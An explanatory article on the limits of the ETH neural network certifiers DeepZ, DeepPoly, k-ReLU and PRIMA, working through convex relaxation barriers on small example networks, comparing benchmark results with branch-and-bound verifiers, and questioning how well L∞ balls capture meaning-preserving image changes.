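# Limits of the neural network certifiers DeepZ, DeepPoly, k-ReLU and PRIMA

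## What the certifiers prove and why they miss some true cases

A neural network certifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves in a stated way for every input in a stated region. Such proofs are useful because an image classifier that labels a picture correctly may label it differently after someone changes the pixels slightly. Testing can find some of these altered pictures, but it cannot cover every picture in the region as a proof does.

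DeepZ (2018), DeepPoly (2019), k-ReLU (2019) and PRIMA (2022) are certification methods from ETH Zurich, and the computer scientist Markus Püschel coauthored the papers on all four. Their design guarantees that whatever they prove is true, but they fail to prove some things that are true. A network small enough to check by hand shows why.

### Robustness, soundness and completeness

The networks these certifiers analyze consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum x. The usual activation function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's prediction.

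An L∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. A network is locally robust at that image if it gives every image in the ball the same label. A proof of local robustness covers only the ball around one image, so each new image needs its own proof. The ball contains too many images to run the network on all of them. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepPoly, that an image from MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel produce 2^784 images.

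A certifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. A certifier can be both, but it can then take a lot of computation. A ReLU neuron is easy to handle when its input keeps the same sign throughout the region, because it then either always passes its input on or always outputs zero. An unstable neuron is one whose input can take both signs. An exact method has to consider two cases for each unstable neuron, and n of them can produce 2^n combinations. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

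The ETH methods give up completeness for speed. They build on abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. The certifier carries forward a simpler set that contains all the values the neurons can take, rather than the exact set. This simpler set is called a convex relaxation because it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If every point of the final set satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce.

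If some point of the final set violates the property, the certifier reports only that it found no proof. According to the DeepZ paper, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), the property may be false or the approximation may have been too coarse. The certifier's result does not show which. Proving that a network is not robust requires finding an image in the ball that receives another label. Without either a proof of robustness or such an image, the case stays undecided. The number of uncertified images in a test is therefore an upper limit on the number of images at which the network is not robust.

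### One small network and five ways to bound it

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduce k-ReLU with a network of two inputs. The part that matters is this:

- x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]
- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆

The property to prove is x₇ ≤ 4, and it is true. If x₃ and x₄ are both positive, x₇ equals 3x₁ − x₂. In that case x₂ is greater than −x₁, so x₇ is less than 4x₁ and therefore less than 4. If only x₄ is positive, x₇ equals 2x₄, which is at most 4. If only x₃ is positive, x₇ is at most 2. x₇ reaches 4 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and its exact range is [0, 4].

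| Method | Description of an unstable neuron | Bounds on x₇ | x₇ ≤ 4 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | lowest and highest value | [0, 6] | no |
| DeepZ | two parallel lines around the ReLU | [−2, 5] | no |
| DeepPoly | one lower and one upper line | [0, 5] | no |
| Triangle relaxation | two lower lines and one upper line | [0, 5] | no |
| 2-ReLU | triangles plus a constraint on both neurons | [0, 4] | yes |

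In plain interval arithmetic, x₃ and x₄ each range over [−2, 2], so x₅ and x₆ range over [0, 2] and x₇ is at most 2 + 2·2 = 6. To reach 6, x₃ and x₄ would both have to equal 2, which would require x₁ = 2. Intervals don't capture the fact that x₃ and x₄ depend on the same inputs.

DeepZ does keep such a record. It writes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, which are variables that range over [−1, 1] and that several neurons can share. A set with this kind of description is a zonotope. With e₁ and e₂ for the two inputs, x₃ = e₁ + e₂ and x₄ = e₁ − e₂ exactly, so the weighted sums cost no precision. The loss comes at the ReLU. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), the slope that gives the enclosed parallelogram the smallest area. One new noise symbol then stands for the position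 of the output between the lines:

ReLU(x) → λx + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both ½, and

- x₅ = ½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃
- x₆ = ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄
- x₇ = 1.5 + 1.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃ + e₄

The absolute values of the four coefficients add up to 3.5, so x₇ lies in [−2, 5]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound because the two contributions of e₂ partly cancel. The lower bound is looser because the lower of the two parallel lines runs below zero, so x₅ and x₆ can take negative values, which a ReLU never outputs.

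DeepPoly drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. For each neuron it stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, together with a numerical range. The upper line is the same as in DeepZ, running from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line is either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area; here the areas tie and DeepPoly takes 0. That gives 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ ½x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ ½x₄ + 1. To bound x₇, DeepPoly substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only inputs remain:

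x₇ ≤ (½x₃ + 1) + 2(½x₄ + 1) = ½x₃ + x₄ + 3 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3 ≤ 5.

Stopping one layer earlier, at the numerical ranges of x₅ and x₆, would have given 6 again.

Both 0 and x are valid lower bounds for a ReLU, but DeepPoly keeps only one of them for each neuron. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues explain that keeping both would multiply the number of bounds during substitution. A sum over p neurons with positive weights would have 2^p possible lower bounds, and the number would grow again at the next layer.

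The triangle relaxation keeps all three constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y at or below the upper line. These enclose a triangle in the plane of a neuron's input and output, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. Finding the best bound now requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, instead of simple substitution. For the example network, this doesn't improve the upper bound, which is still 5.

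### The single-neuron barrier

The bound of 5 comes from the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 2. The network computes x₅ = 0 and x₆ = 2 for this input, but the triangle for x₅ allows any value up to 1 when x₃ = 0. Taking x₅ = 1 and x₆ = 2 gives 1 + 2·2 = 5.

No better choice of lines for that one neuron would help. The points (x₃, x₅) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both occur in the network, and (0, 1) is their midpoint, so every convex set in that plane that contains the real points also contains (0, 1). For the other neuron, x₄ is 0 at both real points and therefore at their midpoint, so nothing in the network's behaviour supports combining x₅ = 1 with x₄ = 2. A set that describes only x₃ and x₅ cannot exclude that combination.

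Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They put a large family of earlier methods into one framework, which includes DeepZ as a case where the two bounding lines must have equal slopes and DeepPoly as a case without that restriction. They showed that no method in the framework can do better than the best convex relaxation of each activation separately, which for ReLU is the triangle. They also proved that bounding the dual of the optimization problem, a popular alternative, has the same limit.

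To measure this effect on real networks, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem to optimality for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The smallest perturbation with which an attack changed the label was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest perturbation for which the earlier, faster method of Wong and Kolter could prove robustness. Solving the relaxation exactly increased the provable perturbation size only slightly. A weak attack could account for part of this gap, but a gap also remained when they compared the share of images that a relaxed verifier leaves unproved with the answers of an exact solver. So better tuning of DeepPoly's lines will not remove most of the failures. Current verifiers do tune these lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete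 Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the slope of the lower line as a parameter to optimize. Tuning that slope does not change the bound of 5 in the example network, because the bound uses only the upper lines.

k-ReLU gets past the barrier by relaxing k neurons of a layer together. In the example, |x₃| + |x₄| never exceeds 2. Since 2·ReLU(x) − x equals |x|, it follows that

2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

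The separate triangles imply only that the left-hand side is at most 4. The joint constraint and x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ together imply that x₅ + x₆ is at most 1 + x₁, and so at most 2. Adding x₆ ≤ 2 once more gives x₇ ≤ 4, which is the property to be proved.

The general procedure does not depend on such an identity. k-ReLU divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k, putting together those whose triangles have the largest areas. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to compute upper bounds on every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^k − 1 constraints. For k = 2, these are the four sides of a box and four diagonal cuts. k-ReLU then splits the resulting shape into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, applies the ReLUs exactly on each piece, and takes the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the results. It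 computes the new bounds by solving linear programs over the combined constraints.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of bounding neurons jointly on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The volume of the box enclosing the possible outputs fell from about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles to about 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. Volume in ten output dimensions exaggerates the gain in any single bound, but even with pairs the box is narrower by an average factor of about five per dimension. The number of pieces doubles with every neuron added to a group, which is why k stays small and why PRIMA, the successor, approximates the convex hulls. The need to limit computation still shapes new methods. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), for example, proposes joint bounds for only a few selected neurons.

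"Single-neuron barrier" is a slightly loose name, because a relaxation can treat one neuron at a time and still be tighter than the triangle. For example, a network can compute max(x₁, x₂) on [0, 1]² as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It has one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group and falls back on the triangle for every k, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 when the true maximum is 1. The remedy is to relate the neuron's output to x₁ and x₂ individually, and not just to their difference. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), by Christian Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, does this in general with a single-neuron relaxation that includes the weighted sum feeding the neuron and the known bounds on each term.

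*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two variables has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, however its neurons are arranged.

### Why larger groups do not close the gap

Pairs fixed the small example and triples did better than pairs on the larger network, but the gap remains even when a certifier treats a whole layer as a single group. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* for the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull for all neurons of a layer at once. k-ReLU and PRIMA are looser versions of this relaxation, so they also fail wherever it does.

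Their example again takes two inputs from [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

- u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs. Whenever u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When either of them is zero, that coordinate alone contributes 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

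The input (−1, −1) produces (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. The output at (1, 1) is 0, so the relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0, and a certifier that uses it cannot prove even that the output is positive.

The constraints on later layers cannot exclude (1, 1) once the earlier ones admit it. A layerwise relaxation links each layer only to the next, and its constraints on later layers must admit every point that the earlier ones allow, or the method would risk being unsound.

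The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 but leaves the relaxed bound at 0 or below. This also multiplies the whole range of outputs by 1,000, so the error does not grow relative to that range. Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can be arbitrarily large too, using a separate construction in which the relaxed range is wider than the true range by any chosen factor.

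Treating several layers jointly does not help either, even if a relaxation computes exact convex hulls over any r consecutive layers. If more than r layers that copy their input are inserted between the first half of the example and the second, the network still computes the same function. But no window of r layers reaches from one half to the other, so the relaxation again allows the point (1, 1). The proof works even if r grows with the network, as long as it stays below some fixed fraction of the depth. Only a relaxation that spans the whole network at once avoids this, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh, two common smooth activation functions. Mao and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 and have formalized all the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks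 each step.

The theorem shows that for every convex relaxation, a network can be constructed on which that relaxation fails. It doesn't show how often trained networks behave like the constructed ones. It does show that using more computing power to handle larger groups, or more layers but not all of them, can't turn a convex relaxation into a complete certifier.

### Rewriting the network or splitting the region

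Mao and colleagues prove that two additions restore completeness. One is to rewrite the network with extra neurons so that it computes the same function on the region but is easier to bound. Suppose the output y has true minimum m and true maximum n. Appending the step

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

changes nothing on the region, because the expression equals y whenever y lies between m and n. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and a relaxation that treats them jointly retains this fact, so the final bounds come out as exactly m and n. The catch is obvious: to write down the extra neurons one must already have the answer. Mao and colleagues say themselves that the construction is not practical. Its interest is theoretical. For any function that a ReLU network can compute, some network exists that computes it and that a joint relaxation bounds exactly, whereas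 for the triangle the maximum of two numbers is already out of reach.

The practical approach is to split the region and bound each part separately. Complete verifiers do this by branch and bound. They pick an unstable neuron, split the problem into the inputs that make it active and those that make it inactive, and repeat until they have decided every case. Within each subproblem the chosen neuron is linear, so it has no relaxation error. In the network with x₇, a single split on the sign of x₃ is enough to prove x₇ ≤ 4, even with DeepPoly's bounds. Where x₃ ≤ 0, x₅ is 0 and x₇ ≤ 2(½x₄ + 1) = x₄ + 2 ≤ 4. Where x₃ ≥ 0, x₅ is x₁ + x₂ and x₇ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + 2 = 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.

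Singh and colleagues similarly write in the DeepPoly paper that they designed the verifier to be incomplete so that it would scale, and that refining the input iteratively would make it complete. Cutting the input region into smaller boxes is not quite the same as splitting on neurons, as the example shows. In a box of side δ at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the neuron x₃ is still unstable, and DeepPoly's upper bound on x₇ is 4 + δ/2. Shrinking the box brings the bound arbitrarily close to 4, but never to 4 itself. This hardly matters for robustness, where the certifier has to show that one score is strictly greater than another. If that is true throughout the ball, the scores differ by at least some positive margin, and sufficiently small boxes make the bounds tight enough to prove it.

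Splitting can require exponentially many cases. Mao and colleagues show that branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) cases to get exact bounds for a network that computes the maximum of d inputs by repeating the two-input construction. The tightest layerwise relaxation is exact on that network without splitting, but it takes a lot of computation when the layers are large.

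## The cost of precision and the size of network that can be certified

The running time of a joint relaxation depends mainly on how many neurons it treats together. A set that describes k neurons has 2k dimensions, one for each neuron's input and one for its output. k-ReLU computes the exact convex hull of the set's 2^k pieces. If the pieces have v corners in total, the best exact hull algorithms need on the order of v^k steps, and v grows with k. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) reports that computing the exact hull for a single group of four ReLU neurons takes several minutes.

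k-ReLU therefore has to be sparing with its groups. It takes at most three neurons at a time and draws them from sets of at most five. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs, and with sets of five at most 200 of those pairs ever share a group. For all other pairs, the relaxation has no constraint that relates the two neurons directly.

### How PRIMA makes joint relaxations cheaper

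PRIMA uses many small, overlapping groups of neurons. For ReLU networks, it usually forms groups of three from sets of 100 neurons and lets two groups share at most one neuron. Any two neurons in a set can then appear together in at most one group, so a set yields at most 1,650 of the 161,700 possible groups. The exact choice of groups matters little, since random groups gave about 90% of the improvement from PRIMA's own selection.

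For each group of k neurons, PRIMA starts from the same 3^k − 1 input constraints (26 for three neurons) and the same 2^k pieces as k-ReLU. It then applies Müller and colleagues' split-bound-lift method, which adds the outputs one at a time, merging the pieces in pairs along the way, so most of the hulls it computes have fewer than 2k dimensions.

The small k-ReLU example network illustrates the steps. Its output is x₇ = x₅ + 2x₆, and the inputs to its two unstable neurons, x₃ and x₄, satisfy |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2. This region is a diamond, which the axes divide into four triangles.

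1. PRIMA adds the output x₆, which equals x₄ where x₄ ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere. Merging the two triangles with x₃ ≥ 0 gives the constraint x₃ − x₄ + 2x₆ ≤ 2. Merging the other two gives −x₃ − x₄ + 2x₆ ≤ 2.
2. It adds the output x₅, which equals x₃ in the first half and 0 in the second. Since 2x₅ − x₃ = |x₃| in both halves, both constraints become 2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2.

k-ReLU uses the same joint constraint for this network. The first step needed hulls in three dimensions, and only the last step needed hulls in four.

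PRIMA also approximates the hulls. It works in a dual space, where a shape's corners become faces, its faces become corners, and the hull of two shapes becomes an intersection. The standard exact method adds one shape's constraints to the other shape one at a time, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the constraints at once, so the number of corners grows at most quadratically, but it may miss some corners. Missing a corner in the dual space means missing a constraint in the original space, so the computed hull can be too large but never too small, and the certifier remains sound.

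Müller and colleagues compared approximate and exact hulls on about 360 groups of three neurons, all taken from analyzing one MNIST image. The approximate hulls were about 200 times faster to compute. They also had 44 constraints on average instead of 156, which speeds up the linear program that follows. Their volume was only about 5% larger than the exact hulls', whereas separate triangles enclose about four times the exact volume.

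The speed-up also makes joint relaxations practical for sigmoid and tanh networks. Computing the exact hull for three neurons in these networks can take minutes, while PRIMA needs about 10 milliseconds. On a tanh network with 900 neurons, DeepPoly proved 18 of 100 images robust and PRIMA proved 52. The average time per image was 0.4 seconds with DeepPoly and 186 seconds with PRIMA.

### A network of 510 neurons

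One of the test networks has 510 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards, and was trained on MNIST with standard training. Müller and colleagues analyzed the first 1,000 test images with ε = 0.026, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network classifies 960 of them correctly. Attacks change the network's classification of 118 of these, so at most 842 are robust.

DeepPoly proves about 16% of the images robust. kPoly, which combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, proves 441 images robust and takes 307 seconds per image. The single-neuron relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proves 429 at 137 seconds per image. PRIMA proves 510 and leaves 332 undecided. It takes 159 seconds per image, or about 42 hours for the whole test on a 20-core processor.

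Joint constraints explain only part of PRIMA's lead over DeepPoly. On the first 100 images, PRIMA certified 21 with triangle constraints alone and 28 with joint constraints added. Groups of four neurons, more overlap and larger sets did not increase the number certified, although some of these settings took about ten times as long. The largest gain came from combining joint constraints with a separate linear program to tighten the bounds of each unstable neuron. With these tighter bounds, PRIMA certified 27 images using triangle constraints alone and 45 using joint constraints.

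Two further steps raised the number to 54 and then 60. Both use mixed-integer programs, which describe each unstable neuron exactly by giving it an on/off variable, but the solving time can double with each added neuron. PRIMA used the first of these steps on the second layer in the 1,000-image test, so its 510 proofs already depend on some exact search. Müller and colleagues report that encoding more layers this way does not scale, even on networks of this size.

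### Why neuron counts mislead

PRIMA also certifies networks with more than 200 times as many neurons, and does so faster. The table gives its results on 1,000 images per network. "Possibly robust" is the number of images on which no attack succeeded.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correct | Possibly robust | Proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 510 | ordinary | 0.026 | 960 | 842 | 510 | 159 |
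| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | ordinary | 0.015 | 950 | 911 | 612 | 395 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | ordinary | 0.12 | 980 | 733 | 640 | 51 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | certified | 0.3 | 929 | 790 | 775 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | adversarial | 2/255 | 631 | 550 | 482 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 107,496 | certified | 8/255 | 290 | 248 | 248 | 1.9 |

PRIMA leaves only 15 of the MNIST ConvBig network's images undecided, even though the network has 94 times as many neurons as the smallest one and its ε is more than eleven times as large. The difference comes from certified training. Adversarial training shows a network attacked images, whereas certified training computes a certifier's bounds and penalizes the network when they fail to prove the right label. This makes the relaxation accurate on the trained network.

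The ResNet classifies 290 of 1,000 images correctly in a task with ten labels, where guessing would get about 100 right. Müller and colleagues say that adversarial and certified training make networks easier to certify but less accurate, so normally trained networks are the more relevant test. They add that the ResNet is so heavily regularized that even an exact solver can handle it.

Better relaxations also gain little on such networks. On the certifiably trained ConvBig, PRIMA certifies 775 images, compared with 771 for the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues and 736 for kPoly. On the ResNet, PRIMA certifies 248 and kPoly 245. A high success rate on a large network is therefore weak evidence that a certifier is precise, unless one also knows how the network was trained and how accurate the network is.

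Certified training has improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six recent networks, each on 10,000 test images. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the more accurate of two networks classifies 57.7% of the images correctly and has proofs for 34.6%. The ResNet's figures were 29% and 24.8%, on a smaller sample. With ε = 2/255, one network reaches 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy, the share of images with both the right label and a proof. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get well over 90% right, so certified training still loses accuracy, though less than before.

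A wider version of that last network is more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3%. The certifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If both networks were robust on all their undecided images, the wider one would have the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

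### GPUPoly and the steering-angle network

DeepPoly becomes slow on large networks because its backward substitution starts again for every layer and multiplies large matrices at each step. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2021) gives its time complexity as O(L²N³) for L layers of N neurons, compared with O(LN²) for interval arithmetic. Doubling the width therefore multiplies DeepPoly's work by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. The paper's program, GPUPoly, runs this kind of analysis on graphics processors.

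The PRIMA paper compares the two programs on an adversarially trained network that predicts steering angles from a car's camera images. The network uses NVIDIA's DAVE architecture and has 107,032 neurons and over 27 million connections. Here a certifier computes a range that contains every steering angle the network could output for images in the L∞ ball, rather than proving that a label stays the same.

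On unaltered images the network's average error is 7.37°. With ε = 2/255, attacks raise it to 11.46°. GPUPoly proves in 2.4 seconds per image that the average worst-case error is at most 18.35°. PRIMA lowers this bound to 17.05° but takes 240 seconds, so running a hundred times as long closes about a fifth of the gap between the error under attack and GPUPoly's bound. The range of possible angles that PRIMA proves is still 17° wide on average.

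At ε = 1/255, the certified errors are 10.35° and 10.17°, and an attack causes an error of 9.41°. For changes this small, the method that needs less computation is nearly as good as the other.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The strongest certifiers now apply a fast relaxation like DeepPoly's to many subproblems, which they create by splitting on unstable neurons. Graphics processors suit this approach because they can bound large batches of subproblems in parallel. PRIMA, by contrast, depends on a linear programming solver that runs on an ordinary processor, and Müller and colleagues identify that solver as its main bottleneck on large networks.

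In 2022 the two approaches performed about equally well. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound certifier that runs on graphics processors, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each of two networks. PRIMA certified 57 images and β-CROWN 43 on the network with 6,244 neurons, while PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN 46 on the one with 16,634.

By 2026 branch and bound was clearly ahead. In the annual competition VNN-COMP, the organizers run every certifier on cloud machines of equal cost and award points for proving a property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. ERAN, the ETH software that contains DeepZ, DeepPoly, k-ReLU and PRIMA, was not among the 13 entries in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code,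 came second with 3,108.

The ideas behind the ETH methods are still in use, though. α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, an older method whose bounds are equivalent to DeepPoly's according to the PRIMA paper. The "α" stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program tunes by gradient ascent, and the "β" for multipliers that incorporate the split constraints into the bounds. For example, in the branch where a neuron's input x is at least 0, adding βx with β ≥ 0 to an upper bound keeps it valid, and a good choice of β makes it tighter. PyRAT, which came third, and CORA, which came sixth, use zonotopes, as DeepZ does.

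SuperSimple, an entry that does no splitting, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN's bounds with and without tuned slopes, and then stops. On ACAS Xu, a set of 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved 54 properties. α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Larger image classifiers are harder to certify. One benchmark has two networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 labels, and the larger network is almost a standard ResNet-18. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, found counterexamples in 33 and left 40 undecided. SuperSimple proved none, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the cases that CROWN can prove without tuning. They had also used CROWN's bounds to train these networks, so the results are again weak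 evidence about ordinary classifiers.

The size of network that can be certified also depends on how many inputs can vary. α,β-CROWN decided 20 of 21 problems about image generators, some containing vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary in these problems. The largest classifier in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 input values, and some of its 18 problems allow only one pixel to change.

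### The trade-off in newer relaxations

Faster hardware and better search have not removed the trade-off between tight bounds and fast computation. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between linear programs, which are fast but loose, and semidefinite programs, which are tighter but much slower. A semidefinite relaxation also tracks products of variables, such as an input x times a neuron's output z. It puts all these products into one large matrix and is slow because it imposes a condition on the whole matrix.

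Maleki and colleagues select only some of the products. For each one, they introduce variables η, ξ and ζ for xz, x² and z², and require that η² ≤ ξζ. Adding more products never loosens the bound, but it increases the computing time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method certifies more images than linear programming and is competitive with α,β-CROWN. On a fully connected MNIST network, it is orders of magnitude faster than semidefinite programming.

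They save further time by trying fast relaxations first and using slower ones only for the labels that remain. On the MNIST network, this matched the semidefinite method's certified accuracy and cut its average running time by up to 86%. PRIMA similarly tries DeepPoly or GPUPoly first and adds joint constraints only when that fails.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are difficult for these certifiers. Their attention layers multiply computed values with each other and apply a function called softmax, so a certifier has to relax these operations as well as any ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both support transformers, but those in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark's designers kept the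 networks shallow and narrow because larger ones are hard to verify, and replaced the usual layer normalization with a simpler kind. The problems use ε = 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image.

In safeNLP, the competition's benchmark for language, the certifier analyzes only a small network with 128 hidden neurons, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The small network then sorts the sentences into two classes, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each test draws a box around the points produced by reworded versions of a sentence. The certifier has to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the same class, but this proof does not cover rewordings that land outside the box.

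None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that generates text. Research on verifying such models has begun, and they cite a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen whose title includes the phrase "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". For now, when a language model is deployed, deterministic certifiers can prove properties only of a small classifier that screens its inputs, and the proof doesn't extend to the text the model generates.

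## The input changes that a certificate covers

Nearly all the success rates so far are for proofs about L∞ balls, so it matters how well these balls match the changes that don't alter a picture's meaning.

### Why the L∞ ball became the standard

Ideally, a robustness test would look for any image that a network labels differently from a person. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that this definition proved difficult to work with because it depends on human judgement. Researchers instead take an image with a known label, allow small changes to it, and assume that these changes don't alter the correct label. They usually define "small" using a distance such as L∞.

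The L∞ ball also has technical advantages. A single number, ε, defines it, which makes methods easy to compare. It gives each pixel its own interval and imposes no other condition, so the certifiers can represent it exactly. For each pixel, DeepZ uses one noise symbol, and DeepPoly uses a constant lower bound and a constant upper bound. All the approximation error then arises inside the network. Attacks are also easy to build, because an attacker can follow the gradient of the network's scores and, after each step, move any pixel that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

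A reviewer of the DeepZ paper wrote in 2018 that it was "not so clear which adversarial attacks are prevented this way". Singh and colleagues replied that the network provably gives the same result throughout a small region around the data. The reviewer still wanted an experiment comparing existing attacks with the verified regions. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper's ε of 0.085 was very small for MNIST, where work on attacks typically used 0.3.

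### A ball that is too small and too large

Shifting a black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel leaves it looking like the same digit to a person, but flips some pixels along the edges of the strokes between 0 and 1. The L∞ distance between the two images is therefore 1, the maximum. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so no useful classifier could be robust on it.

Much smaller shifts also fall outside the usual balls. With linear interpolation, moving a sharp edge by a fraction s of a pixel changes the pixels along it by s. The ball with ε = 0.026, one of those used to test PRIMA, therefore covers shifts of at most 0.026 pixels for a sharp-edged digit. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also notes that even a small geometric change can require wide pixel intervals.

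Tramèr and colleagues showed that the ball can also be too large. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the ball. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

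With ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of its images and the hand editing on 26%. With ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The evaluators all gave the same label for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The certificate is mathematically correct, but if a ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, proving that the network answers "3" throughout the ball also proves that it is wrong about that image.

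The program and the editor were both trying to change the digit, so these experiments show that such images exist inside the ball but don't measure how often they occur by chance. Still, PRIMA's proofs for the MNIST ConvBig network use ε = 0.3, a standard test radius, and some of them probably cover images that people would read as another digit. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, looks safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. On larger photographs, a change of 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain print.

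Increasing a network's L∞ robustness can worsen this problem. On the ε = 0.4 images that people relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, agreed 8% of the time.

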